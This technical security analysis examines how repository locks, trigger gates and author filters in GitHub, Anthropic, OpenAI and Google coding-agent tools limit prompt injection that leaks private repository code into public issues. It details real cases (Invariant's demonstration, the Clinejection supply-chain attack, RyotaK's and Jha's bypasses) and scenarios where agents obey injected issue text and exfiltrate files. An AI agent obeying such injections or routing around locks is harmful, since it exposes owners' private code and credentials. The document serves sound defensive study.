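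GitLab also suggests dividing a flow between two agents. One reads the merge request and prepares an analysis, and the other posts the analysis without seeing the original text. This makes it harder for an injection to control the second agent. The contents of `billing` can still leak, because the first agent can follow the injected instructions, read `billing` if its tools allow, and include the contents in its analysis, which the second agent then posts as part of a normal review.

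An organisation can make better use of the group boundary by keeping public and private projects in separate top-level groups. GitLab originally used one service account across an instance for its foundational flows. GitLab's *Add foundational Flows to group by default with correct service account* gives limiting token theft and access between groups as reasons for moving to one account per top-level group. If `app` is in a separate group from `billing`, its flow's account can't join `billing`, so the path between them stays closed even if the maintainer can read both. Sharing the groups with each other could give the service account access to both again, so the organisation must avoid doing that.

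## Locking a session to one repository

A maintainer may need an agent to work in `billing` on Monday and in `app` on Tuesday. One token for both repositories is convenient, and it is safe as long as the agent never works on both in the same session. A single-repository lock enforces this by restricting each session to one repository, even though the token's scope covers both.

The rule works because a repository is either public or private. In a session locked to `app`, the agent can read a stranger's issue and post a reply, but R is empty because the agent can't open any private repository. In a session locked to `billing`, the agent can read private code, but U and W are empty because outsiders can't write or read there. Neither session has a route from private to public, even if the agent holds the classic token that allowed 72 routes in the earlier example. The lock also prevents the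 agent from posting in a repository that the attacker owns.

This reasoning holds only if the lock covers every tool the agent has and lasts as long as the conversation. Locks in actual products often fail to meet one of these conditions.

A fixed lock sets the repository before the run starts. A first-touch lock leaves the session open until the agent accesses a repository, then restricts the session to that one. First-touch locks need no planning, but the agent may already have read hostile text before it chooses a repository.

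### First-touch locks in a gateway

Invariant Labs proposed the one-repository rule in its May 2025 disclosure and published it as a short policy for its own product, Guardrails. Guardrails raises a violation if two tool calls in a session are both on a list of repository actions and their `owner` or `repo` arguments differ. In effect, the first of these calls fixes the repository for the rest of the session.

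*MCP Horror Stories* (Docker, 2025) applied the same rule in Docker's MCP Gateway, a program that sits between an AI application and its MCP servers. The gateway can run a script before each tool call. Docker's script records the repository in the first GitHub call and refuses later calls that name a different one. Operators have to add the script themselves when they start the gateway.

Docker showed the script handling two calls. The first read a file in a public repository, which locked the session to that repository, and the script blocked the second when it tried to read a file in a private one. The test shows that the script blocks a call naming a different repository, which is a narrower claim than Docker's description of the policy as "simple but bulletproof". That block would have kept the agent in Invariant's demonstration from opening private files, however persuasive the injection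 was, because the script doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

Some of GitHub's tools have no repository parameter. PolicyLayer lists only a query, sorting options and page numbers as parameters for the GitHub MCP server's code search tool, so a lock that compares `owner` and `repo` has nothing to check. If the lock lets such calls through, an agent locked to `app` can search the organisation's private code for "password" and post the matches in `app`. Even the number of matches can reveal whether any private code fits a given search.

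PolicyLayer rates the search tool as low risk and says it retrieves publicly accessible code. But GitHub says its server can query code in any repository the user can access, so the rating understates the risk for an agent with a broad token. A sound lock would either block the tool or remove results from other repositories before they reach the model.

Tools that list repositories raise the same problem. In Docker's account of Invariant's demonstration, the agent called one of these tools before it read any private files. Repository names can themselves be sensitive, and the leaked details included the name of a private project.

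### When the lock settles on `billing`

A first-touch lock can also fix on the wrong repository. Suppose the maintainer gives an agent the web address of an issue in `app` and asks it to investigate. The agent opens the page with a browser tool, so no GitHub call goes through the gateway. The issue contains an injection that tells the agent to read `billing`. If the agent tries to do so, that is the first GitHub call to reach the gateway, so the lock fixes the session on `billing` and allows the read.

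The agent can no longer comment on `app` through the GitHub MCP server. But if it also has a command line where the maintainer has signed in to `gh`, it can still post the comment that way and make the contents of `billing` public, because the lock only applies to the MCP server.

A fixed lock on `app` would have blocked the read through the MCP server, but `gh` could still have fetched the file if its login had access to `billing`. With either kind of lock, the operator has to check what the agent can do through tools the lock doesn't restrict.

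The lock also needs to last as long as the conversation. Docker's script stores the locked repository's name in a file, and deleting that file lets the session lock onto another repository. But the conversation still contains whatever the agent has read. If a maintainer working in `billing` gets tired of refusals and resets the lock to work in `app`, the original danger returns. Starting a new conversation whenever the lock is reset avoids this.

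### Copilot's fixed lock on changes

According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot can make changes only in the repository that the user specifies when starting the task. It works on one branch at a time and opens one pull request per task.

Reading is limited to the same repository only by default, and a repository administrator can widen it through the MCP settings.

Suppose an administrator of the public repository `app` adds a token for the private repository `billing` so that Copilot can check how the two systems fit together. Copilot still can't change `billing`, but it can now read private code while writing to a public repository. Instructions injected into an `app` issue could lead it to copy code from `billing` into its pull request, and the lock wouldn't prevent this. According to GitHub, Copilot uses the configured tools without asking for approval. The same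 settings also apply to Copilot code review, so the token widens that agent's access too.

The lock on changes prevents an injected agent from damaging other repositories, but the administrator would also have to keep reading limited to `app` to close the cross-repository path from `billing`.

### The `allowed-repos` setting and its default

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets operators choose the lock themselves. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* describes the setting `tools.github.allowed-repos` as a guardrail against unintended access. It limits which repositories the agent can access through its GitHub tools:

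- `"all"` allows every repository that the configured token can access.
- `"public"` allows only public repositories.
- `"current"` allows only the repository where the workflow runs.
- A list of patterns allows chosen repositories. If the organisation is called `acme`, `acme/app` matches one repository, `acme/*` matches all of them, and `acme/app*` matches those whose names begin with `app`.

In September 2026, GitHub's documentation listed the default as `"all"`. The tools start with access to only the workflow's own repository and public repositories, so this default matters only once an operator adds a broader credential. The table shows how many private repositories the tools can read in a workflow that runs in `app`.

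| `allowed-repos` | No added credential | Added token for all three repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted, or `"all"` | 0 | 2 |
| `acme/*` | 0 | 2 |
| `acme/app` and `acme/billing` | 0 | 1 |
| `"public"` | 0 | 0 |
| `"current"` | 0 | 0 |

Setting `"current"` locks the GitHub tools to a single fixed repository. The `"public"` setting lets the agent combine any number of public repositories and leaves R empty, but the agent can encounter hostile text in more places.

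Patterns can match more than their author intended. For example, `acme/app*` also matches a private repository called `app-internal`, even if somebody creates it a year later. If the token covers all the organisation's repositories, the agent can then read the new one without any change to the workflow.

According to GitHub, an operator who sets `allowed-repos` must also set `min-integrity`, which controls whose text the agent sees. A separate setting, also called `allowed-repos`, appears in the part of the workflow file that declares what the workflow may write. It lists additional repositories where the workflow can create things such as issues and comments, so setting it alone doesn't limit what the agent can read.

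### A second repository on disk

The read setting applies only to the GitHub tools. Agentic Workflows can also use the `checkout` setting to copy other repositories onto the runner's disk before the agent starts. Each `checkout` entry can have its own token.

Suppose a workflow in `app` answers new issues and checks out `billing` for reference, with `allowed-repos` set to `"current"`. The GitHub tools will block the agent's request for a file in `billing`. But the checkout put the same file on disk before the agent made its first call, so the agent can open it there and include its contents in a comment on `app`.

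An operator can do the same thing with a custom step that runs GitHub's standard checkout action. GitHub describes this as direct access "without agent involvement". That is true of the copying, but in GitHub's example the agent is then prompted to compare the two repositories' code.

A reviewer therefore has to read the `checkout` entries and custom steps as well as `allowed-repos`. If the agent needs `billing` on disk, limiting its GitHub tools won't protect that repository, so the operator would have to prevent the workflow from sending anything where outsiders can read it.

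### How hosted coding agents limit a session

Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Jules and OpenAI's Codex can each work in the vendor's cloud on a copy of the user's repository. Their limits differ, and some look more like product design than security controls.

Claude Code has no general lock that limits a session to one repository. In November 2026, Anthropic told users they could add several repositories to one session in the browser, but its *Claude Code on the web* said the terminal command for starting a cloud session worked with one repository at a time.

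A proxy between the session and GitHub restricts access to a fixed list of repositories. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that GitHub API requests reach only repositories attached to the session, and that the agent can push code only to the session's current branch. If the user attaches only `app`, an API request for a file in `billing` fails, but with both attached, the agent can read one and open a pull request in the other.

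It is less clear whether the list also limits cloning. Anthropic says cloning through the proxy works normally. It also says that if a user connects GitHub with the `/web-setup` command, which gives Anthropic the user's `gh` token, sessions can access any repository that token can. The agent may therefore be able to clone `billing` even if the user attaches only `app`.

Connecting through the browser limits access more firmly, because sessions can then work in a private repository only if the Claude GitHub App is installed on it. Access was broader in May 2026, when Anthropic's documentation said that either connection method let a session access every repository visible to the user's GitHub account.

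Jules uses one repository per task. Google's *Running Tasks with Jules* instructs the user to select a repository and a branch, and Google's *Managing tasks and repos* says each task runs in its own virtual machine. Google says Jules can access only repositories the user has allowed through GitHub, but the user can allow many. The instructions describe choosing a repository for each task as a setup step and don't state that Jules will refuse access to a second one.

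Google's *FAQ* says Jules's virtual machine has internet access, so Jules could still send data out even under a strict lock on `billing`. Hostile instructions in a web page or third-party package could lead the agent to send private code to an attacker's website.

For Codex, the evidence for a one-repository limit is mostly historical. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) described a separate sandbox for each task, "preloaded with your repository", and OpenAI added optional internet access a few weeks later. In September 2025, keyed-scarp0d (2025) complained in the forum thread *[Codex] Connect Multiple Repo's To One Environment* that users still couldn't do this. In July 2026, Coder (2026), which sells development environments, wrote that OpenAI's cloud was limited to one container per repository.

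OpenAI's *Codex web* says more generally that connecting GitHub lets Codex work with code in the user's repositories. The one-repository limit probably lasted until at least mid-2026, but users saw it as a missing feature. An organisation that relied on the limit for security could lose that protection in an ordinary product update.

### Memory and sessions that share results

Data can also move between repositories through an agent's memory, even when each session is locked to one repository. Suppose an agent works in `billing` on Monday and saves the address of an internal server to its memory. On Tuesday, it starts a session in `app`, loads the memory and reads an issue in which a stranger asks it to post everything it remembers. If the agent complies, it exposes the server's address in `app`.

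GitHub ties Copilot Memory to a repository, so Copilot stores details about it and uses them when it works there again. Google's *New ways to build with Jules, our AI coding agent* announced that Jules remembers preferences and applies them to future tasks. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) said Codex could remember preferences and learn from previous actions. Remembering that a user prefers tabs to spaces is harmless. The risk depends on whether the agent can also save private details and whether its memory follows the user between repositories.

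Claude Code's projects combine sessions more directly. According to Anthropic, one conversation in a project coordinates parallel cloud sessions on the user's repositories and reports back. Even if each session has only one repository attached, a session in `billing` could report private content to the main conversation, and Claude could then include it in instructions to a session in `app`. To prevent this, a lock would have to treat the whole project as one session.

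### What the rule costs

A strict lock prevents some ordinary and useful work. In *Development environments for your cloud agents*, Whitmore, Wetterau and Bradford argue that "an agent confined to a single repo has limited usefulness" because most engineering work in large companies spans several repositories. They work on the coding tool Cursor and were announcing environments that combine repositories. Cursor's *Development environments for cloud agents* describes this feature as available for both cloud agents and automations. The announcement promoted a product, but the need is real, since a change to a shared library, for example, can break programs in other repositories.

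Documentation is another example. The team behind Aspire, a set of tools for building distributed applications, keeps its product and documentation in separate repositories, according to the team's account published by GitHub. When somebody merges a product change, an agent decides whether the documentation needs updating and, if so, drafts a pull request in the documentation repository. Over 30 days in May and early June 2026, the workflow ran 396 times and produced 82 pull requests. The team merged all of them, after a median of 44.8 hours.

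A lock on the product repository would have stopped the agent from drafting those pull requests. The Aspire team set `allowed-repos` to the very broad pattern `microsoft/*` but gave the workflow a GitHub App token for just two repositories, so the token sets the real limit. Both repositories are public, so R is empty and the path is closed even though the session combines them. If someone later added a private Microsoft repository to the token, the pattern would let the agent read it.

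The one-repository rule is therefore stricter than necessary for preventing leaks. An agent can safely combine two public repositories, and it can safely copy issues from `app` into a private tracker as long as it posts nothing back in public. If it also reads the tracker to look for duplicates and then comments on `app`, it could leak private content. A more flexible lock would have to check who can read each repository and account for changes, such as somebody making a private one public. The strict rule is easier to enforce because it only requires comparing names, but teams whose work spans repositories will have a reason to turn it off.

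## Who may start the agent

A trigger gate controls who may start the agent, usually by requiring write access to the repository. Tokens and locks limit what the agent can reach once it is running.

GitHub Actions starts a workflow in response to an event, such as a new issue, a comment or a label. Each event records the account that caused it, which is called the actor. A trigger gate looks up the actor's role and stops the run if the role is too low. Ordinary code does this before the model receives anything, so the wording of an issue does not affect the result.

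The actor may not have written the text the agent reads, though. A stranger who opens an issue in `app` is both actor and author. If a maintainer then replies "please look into this" and names the agent, the maintainer is the actor, but the stranger still wrote most of the text. The table shows some common cases under a gate that requires write access.

| What happens in `app` | Account the gate checks | Does the agent start? | Outsiders' text it may then read |
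|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue | The stranger | No | None |
| A stranger names the agent in a comment | The stranger | No | None |
| A maintainer names the agent in a comment on the stranger's issue | The maintainer | Yes | The issue and everyone's comments |
| A maintainer labels the stranger's issue | The maintainer | Yes | The issue and everyone's comments |
| A bot opens a pull request to update a dependency | The bot | If the settings allow that bot | Release notes from the dependency |
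| A timer starts a daily summary | No outsider caused the event | Yes | Every open issue |

Teams can easily overlook bots when deciding who may start an agent. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, often copies the new version's release notes into its pull request. A team that lets Dependabot start its review agent has approved the account that posts the notes, but not the people on the other project who wrote them. When a timer starts the agent, there is no caller to check, so a role-based gate doesn't block anyone's text.

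### What the gates check by default

When GitHub launched Copilot's cloud agent in 2025, then called coding agent, only people with write access could give it work. A maintainer could still assign it an issue written by a stranger, and the stranger's description then became part of the task.

Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's agent inside GitHub Actions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, somebody can start the agent by mentioning `@claude` in a comment, or a maintainer can write a prompt that runs automatically on any GitHub event. By default, the account that triggers the agent needs write access to the repository. The setting `allowed_non_write_users` exempts listed accounts from this requirement, and an asterisk exempts everyone on GitHub. A separate setting, `allowed_bots`, controls which bots can start the agent.

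OpenAI's equivalent is codex-action. Its README, *Codex GitHub Action*, describes `allow-users`, which adds named accounts to those that already have write access, and `allow-bots`, which lets apps and bots skip the write-access check and is off by default. In its guide to the action, OpenAI tells users to list extra trusted accounts explicitly or leave the field empty, and to prefer trusted events or explicit approvals over letting everyone run Codex.

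Google's run-gemini-cli originally did not check who was starting the agent. Wang, Hou and colleagues reported this to Google, along with a flaw in one of the action's official example workflows (*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, 2026). That workflow gathered open issues, asked Gemini to choose labels for them and passed the answer to a script. The script checked the labels but not the issue numbers, so text in one issue could cause the script to relabel another. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a close variant.

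Google corrected the example and added the concern about access control to its security guidelines. These edits didn't put a caller check in the action, and Google's larger security update that spring didn't describe one either. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which gives the flaws the maximum severity of 10, lists two changes. Gemini no longer automatically trusts a project's configuration files when it runs unattended, and it now enforces a list of permitted commands in a mode where it used to ignore it. Both changes restrict what a run can do after it has started. Users still have to judge whether their workflow handles trusted or untrusted input.

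A caller check would add little protection in a scheduled version of that example, because a timer starts the run and the agent then reads the strangers' issues.

GitHub Agentic Workflows checks the actor's role in a job that runs before the agent, and normally requires write access or higher. GitHub also blocks pull requests from forks by default. Outsiders usually have to propose changes from a fork, so this rule keeps out their code as well as their accounts. A workflow can allow forks from a chosen organisation, or from anyone. Outsiders may still be able to comment on a pull request that a team member opened from inside the repository, and the fork rule doesn't cover those comments.

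Another setting skips runs according to the author's relationship to the project. GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance uses it to skip comments by owners, members and collaborators. The agent responds only to people outside those groups, which is the reverse of the usual trigger restriction. This makes sense for moderation because maintainers' comments rarely need moderating.

GitHub's *Frontmatter*, a guide to the settings at the top of a workflow file, describes a limit on how often one person can start a workflow. By default, the limit exempts people with write access or higher, so it mainly affects workflows that other people can start. At its strictest, it allows each account one run every three hours, or eight a day, so an attacker with ten accounts could start eighty runs a day.

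### How many workflows have a working gate

Wang and colleagues also measured how common these checks are. They collected AI-assisted actions from GitHub's marketplace and searches, and found 1,033 with metadata they could analyse. A language model classified each action from its documentation and source files. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand and agreed with the model on 95.9% of the fields.

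Only 21 of the 1,033 actions explicitly checked the caller. Although 301 of the actions did not use a language model, 21 is still less than 3% of the remaining 732.

Counting actions also gives a rarely used action the same weight as a popular one. Of the ten actions that at least 100 workflows used, two had a caller check. These were Claude Code Action, which appeared in 5,212 workflows, and Codex-action, which appeared in 492. Together they account for about 43% of the 13,392 workflows in the study, so built-in checks are much more common than the count of actions suggests.

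The researchers then examined how those 13,392 workflows handled outsiders' text. Their program, TaintAWI, reads a workflow file without running the workflow and traces text from an event, such as an issue's title, into a model's prompt and on into later scripts. It found 881 workflows in which outsiders' text had such a path, then checked whether something stopped an outsider from starting the run.

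Of the 881 workflows, 362 had an effective guard. In 306 of these, the only effective guard was the action's own check. In 27, it was a check written into the workflow, and 29 had both. TaintAWI reported the remaining 519 workflows as vulnerable. The researchers reviewed each of these by hand, confirmed that 496 were exploitable, and rejected 23 as false alarms.

"Confirmed" here means that the researchers judged an attack possible, not that they attacked 496 live projects. Maintainers' replies give these judgments some outside support, since 24 of the 26 responses to the team's disclosures accepted the problem or fixed it. The true number of vulnerable workflows is probably higher than 496, because the researchers checked 400 alerts raised only by other scanners and found 13 vulnerable workflows that TaintAWI had missed.

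### Why the action should be safe by default

Action-level checks protected 335 of the 881 workflows, and checks written by maintainers protected 56. Wang and colleagues conclude that action developers should build the check in, so that maintainers have to choose to remove it.

Their figures allow a more direct comparison. The table divides the confirmed cases for each action by the number of workflows that used it.

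| Action | Built-in caller check | Workflows using it | Confirmed exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

Anthropic makes both Claude actions. The base action does not check who triggers it, and workflows that use it were about 35 times as likely to be exploitable.

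The check can't explain the whole difference, because people also use these actions for different jobs. A workflow that never reads public issues has nothing to exploit. GitHub's ai-inference only sends a prompt to a model and returns the text, but many projects use it to summarise new issues written by strangers. The way TaintAWI counts workflows matters too, because it looks for text that the workflow file inserts into the prompt. If the file passes only an issue number and the agent fetches the issue itself, TaintAWI is unlikely to count the workflow, although the stranger's words still reach the model. The 0.2% for Claude Code Action therefore probably underestimates how often outsiders can influence it.

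Wang and colleagues recommend fetching the issue this way as a safer pattern. It keeps the stranger's text out of the maintainer's prompt, but the model still receives that text as tool output. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion gives some reason to doubt that the model will always treat it only as data.

Another reason to put the check in the action is that people copy example workflows, and a later fix to the example doesn't reach their copies. GitHub corrected its official template for summarising issues in late February 2026, but 93 of TaintAWI's 519 findings were copies of the older version. A fix to an action can reach every workflow that follows its latest release.

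In the 496 confirmed cases, an outsider can get an agent or script to misbehave. Of these, 391 could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, and 307 could run commands or tools (many could do both). Wang and colleagues don't count how many workflows held a credential for a second private repository, so the share of the 496 that could go on to leak one is unknown. If a vulnerable workflow in `app` has only its `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a stranger may be able to relabel issues or run commands on the runner, but can't reach `billing`.

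### Wildcards and the Cline attack

Requiring write access to start the agent doesn't help if the maintainer sets the check to admit everyone, as vendors did in their own workflows. In OpenAI's repository for Codex, a workflow that asked the agent to label each new issue had `allow-users` set to an asterisk. Wang and colleagues reported this to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report. Tenki, which sells a code reviewer, points out that Anthropic's example workflow for issue triage, later copied by other projects, also admitted all users, although Anthropic's security documentation called the setting risky.

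On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding tool with millions of installations, added a workflow of this kind. Any GitHub account could start its triage agent, which used Claude Code Action and had access to a command line. *Clinejection*, by adnanthekhan, the security researcher who found the flaw, uses a copy of the repository to show that an issue's title could lead the agent to run an outsider's code.

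The maintainers had limited the workflow's `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and the only secret the agent could access directly was the API key for Claude. But workflows in a repository can share a cache of files that speeds up builds, and code running in the triage job could tamper with that cache. The job that published Cline's nightly releases used files from the cache and held the credentials for publishing Cline. Limiting the triage job's token didn't contain the damage, because the job shared a cache with one that had more privileges.

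He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company and went public on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow the same day. It also meant to revoke its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the release installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machine of every developer who updated during an eight-hour window.

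Snyk attributes the release to the same flaw. This is very likely correct, though adnanthekhan couldn't confirm that the intruder had used the triage workflow. He had seen signs of tampering in Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February, and called the workflow the most obvious way in.

The default check for write access would have stopped a stranger's new issue from starting this agent. Yet he didn't ask Cline to restore that check. He advised the company to remove the agent's command-line access and its ability to edit files, and to keep shared caches out of release jobs. A stranger can do much less with a triage agent that can only read files and make a few necessary GitHub calls.

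### Bots that passed the check

Outsiders could also get past Claude Code Action's write-access check in projects that had left it on. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, the check let through any GitHub App, whatever permissions it held. Anyone can create a GitHub App and act through it.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how a single issue could compromise a repository that used the vulnerable workflow, including Anthropic's own repository for the action. An attacker who took over that repository could have put malicious code into the action, and from there into the projects that run it. RyotaK reported the bypass in January 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic fixed the core problem within four days, made further changes through the spring and rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity. The fixes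 are in version 1.0.94.

The bug was fixed quickly, in four days, but attackers didn't need it where a project had allowed outsiders to start the agent. RyotaK notes that people had exploited variants of the misconfigurations he describes before he published.

The underlying mistake was to treat "bot" as a level of trust. A bot account only means that a program is acting, and somebody owns that program. Allowing only specific bots avoids this mistake, provided each bot's owner is trustworthy and the team has considered whose text the bot passes on. Codex-action's `allow-bots` setting exempts all apps and bots, but fortunately OpenAI left it off by default. By May 2026 codex-action also had an `allow-bot-users` setting, whose name suggests that it takes a list of specific bots.

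### Text that changes after a maintainer has approved the run

A maintainer who starts an agent on an issue has at least had the chance to read the issue first. But someone could add text after the maintainer starts the agent and before it reads the thread, so Claude Code Action leaves out comments written or edited after the event that triggered the run.

Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a way round this in version 1.0.185, well after the release that fixed the bot problem. It affected runs that start when somebody applies a label. The action checked the permissions of the maintainer who applied the label, but it took its cut-off time from the newest event with the same label name, regardless of who caused that event. A collaborator with the triage role, which allows people to manage labels but not to write code, could not start the run but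 could move the cut-off forward and get a later comment into it.

Jha tested this with local repositories and made-up credentials. The maintainer asked Claude to copy a release-approval value from the discussion into a file. The late comment contained a value but no hostile instruction. Claude copied that value into the file, then committed and pushed the change. When Jha tied the cut-off to the maintainer's own event, the comment never reached the prompt. Each result held in three runs.

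Most progress against prompt injection consists of models refusing suspicious instructions, but the comment in this attack was innocuous, so the model had nothing to refuse. The attack requires, among other things, a collaborator with the triage role, good timing and a task in which the added data affects the result. Anthropic rated the attack 7.5 out of 10 and had not confirmed a fixed version by 24 August 2026. Jha advised projects to restrict who can apply the triggering label.

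GitHub offers a different protection in Agentic Workflows, a setting called `lock-for-agent` that locks the issue when the workflow starts and unlocks it before the results are posted. The protection is incomplete because the lock begins only once the workflow is running, which leaves a gap after the triggering event, and because the setting silently skips pull requests.

### Whether a triage agent needs an open gate

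Many projects want an agent because strangers file more issues than the maintainers can read. If starting the agent requires write access, a maintainer has to open each issue and start the agent by hand, which uses up much of the time it was supposed to save. The requirement also prevents the project's own helpers who have only the triage role from starting an agent that sorts issues.

GitHub's guide *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* loosens the default author filter for its triage agent so that the agent can read issues from first-time contributors.

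If anyone can start the agent, an attacker can choose when to run it and keep trying. Suppose each injection attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. An attacker who can start the agent 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If a maintainer has to start each run and does so for only five of the attacker's issues, the chance falls to about 10%. The maintainer may also become suspicious if a new account files several strange issues. Real attackers would probably do better in both cases because they can rewrite failed attempts, and letting them start the agent themselves gives them more failures to learn from.

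The usual compromise is to let anyone start the agent but give it very few permissions. Tenki reports that Anthropic's documentation allowed the open setting for workflows with "extremely limited permissions", such as those that only label issues. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent choose from a fixed set of labels and that ordinary code check the choice before applying it. This is sound advice, but maintainers can misjudge how limited an agent's permissions are. Cline's maintainers, for example, restricted the agent's token but left it access to a command line. Microsoft (2026) describes a separate flaw in Claude Code Action that let a file-reading tool access sensitive files on the runner.

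The compromise can fully block the cross-repository path. If the triage agent in `app` has no access to any private repository, through its token, its disk or anything else, a stranger can start it any number of times without leaking anything from `billing`. The stranger may still waste the project's money or mislabel its issues, but rate limits and label checks help with that. If the agent holds a token for `billing`, letting anyone start it gives every GitHub account a chance to try to extract that repository's contents.

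A team that needs both automatic issue sorting and access to `billing` can use two agents. One sorts new issues automatically and can access only `app`. The other can read `billing` and starts only when a maintainer asks.

### When a maintainer asks about a stranger's issue

The second agent has the stricter gate, but the gate can't keep a stranger's text from reaching it. Suppose a stranger files a bug report in `app` with an injection in it. The agent doesn't start, because the stranger lacks write access. Two days later a maintainer comments on the issue and asks the agent to find the cause. The maintainer passes the gate, so the run starts. The agent reads the issue, obeys the injection, opens a file in `billing` and posts the contents as a comment on `app`, all with calls its token permits.

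All 18 routes from the earlier example remain if the token also covers `keys`. The gate reduces how often a run begins, but it closes these routes only for runs that strangers would have started themselves.

A maintainer who reads the issue before calling the agent adds some protection. An attentive person may well spot an injection in plain view, like the one in Invariant's demonstration. But an agent also receives some text that GitHub hides from readers, and OpenAI, in its checklist, advises users to check HTML comments and other hidden text before passing it to Codex. Few people will do that for a routine bug report, or read 80 comments closely when they wanted the agent to summarise them.

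A stricter design could show the agent only what the authorised caller wrote, so the permission check would also cover the author of the text. A request such as "fix the bug described above" would then fail because the agent couldn't see the description. The maintainer would have to restate the problem, including any error message the stranger had supplied. If the maintainer copied the stranger's report into the request, any injection in it would still reach the agent.

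Invariant's demonstration had no trigger gate, but adding one would have changed nothing, because the user who asked the agent to look at the issues owned both repositories.

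## Whose text the agent is shown

While a trigger gate controls who may start a run, an author filter removes content from the agent's view based on who wrote or approved it. Such a filter could have kept the planted issue in Invariant's demonstration from the model.

The attacker's phrasing doesn't affect the filter's result. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, argues that looking for suspicious wording becomes a cat-and-mouse game, because attackers learn to rephrase an instruction or split it across several fields. Authorship is harder to fake, though products have had trouble checking it.

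### Lockdown mode in GitHub's MCP server

In December 2025, GitHub added an author filter called lockdown mode to its MCP server. Users have to turn it on, which they do on the hosted server by sending an `X-MCP-Lockdown` header. In public repositories, the server then returns text only from people with push access (those who can change the code). Lockdown mode doesn't affect private repositories.

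What the agent receives depends on the tool:

- A request for a single issue or pull request returns an error if its author lacks push access.
- A request for comments, sub-issues, reviews or review comments silently leaves out whatever those people wrote.

Unlike an error, a shortened thread doesn't show that something is missing. If three maintainers and twelve users have discussed a bug in `app`, the agent may summarise the maintainers' comments as though they were the whole discussion. GitHub's list of affected tools also doesn't include those that search issues or read files.

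The same release strips hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, including invisible characters and parts of code blocks that GitHub doesn't display. This should stop some of the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, but not a visible injection like Invariant's.

### Mistakes in checking who has push access

At first, the server checked authors against the repository's list of collaborators. A `GITHUB_TOKEN` or installation token usually can't read that list, and GitHub's API returned an empty list instead of an error, so the server treated everybody as an outsider. In the bug report *Lockdown mode doesn't work from GitHub Actions GITHUB_TOKEN or other S2S tokens*, dsyme wrote that lockdown blocked all content in public repositories, including issues by people with push access.

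In April 2026, a change to the server, *Fix lockdown mode permission check* (kerobbi, 2026), replaced the list with a lookup of one person's permission level. It also made the server trust text from the GitHub Actions bot account. If the lookup fails, the server withholds the text.

The security company Aikido rates the old check as a high risk and warns that attackers could have used it to get past the filter, but gives no example of such an attack. It also lists every version since 0.0.1 as affected, although lockdown mode arrived months after the server's first release. The failure dsyme documented blocked too much text, which supports kerobbi's account that errors led to blocking over Aikido's.

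A later flaw could let strangers' text through on servers that several people shared with lockdown turned on. According to GitHub's advisory, which Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* reproduces, the server ran everybody's permission checks with the first user's token. Lockdown also treats a user's own text as safe, but the server compared each author with the first user instead of the current one. If an outsider to `app` was the first to use a shared server, the outsider's issue could pass the filter when a maintainer later asked about it.

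GitHub rated this flaw 6 out of 10 for severity. The fix, kerobbi's *Lockdown mode* (2026), keeps each user's identity separate. The flaw gave nobody access to other people's data, as kerobbi notes, but it could defeat the purpose of lockdown, which is to keep outsiders' words from the model. NIST's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions from 0.22.0 until 1.1.2 as vulnerable.

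The repaired check can still fail in projects where the user isn't a collaborator. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test in August in which a developer turned lockdown on and requested two issues from GitHub's own MCP server repository, one written by an outsider and the other apparently by a maintainer. Both requests failed because the token wasn't allowed to look up permissions there, although kerobbi had expected the lookup to work with any token on a public repository. The failure is safe, but it makes lockdown useless to a developer who wants an agent to read issues in somebody else's project.

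### Integrity levels in Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows originally relied on lockdown mode too. Its documentation at the time said that workflows with `lockdown: true` failed without an extra access token, so operators had to store one to filter what the agent read. If they gave that token access to more repositories than necessary, they enlarged R while trying to shrink U.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) announced on 9 March that controls based on an author's role would follow in the coming months. They arrived eight days later in version 0.60.0, which replaced automatic lockdown with a minimum integrity level, as GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) of 18 March reports. Integrity here means how far the project's maintainers have vouched for content, either by giving its author a role or by accepting the content itself.

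| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Content from owners, organisation members and collaborators; pull requests from inside a public repository; trusted bots; everything in a private repository |
| `unapproved` | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Content from everyone else, including people with no connection to the project |
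| `blocked` | Content from accounts that the maintainers have listed |

An operator uses the `min-integrity` setting to choose one of the first four levels as the minimum, and the agent receives only content at that level or higher. If the operator omits the setting, the minimum is `approved` for a public repository, and a private repository has no minimum.

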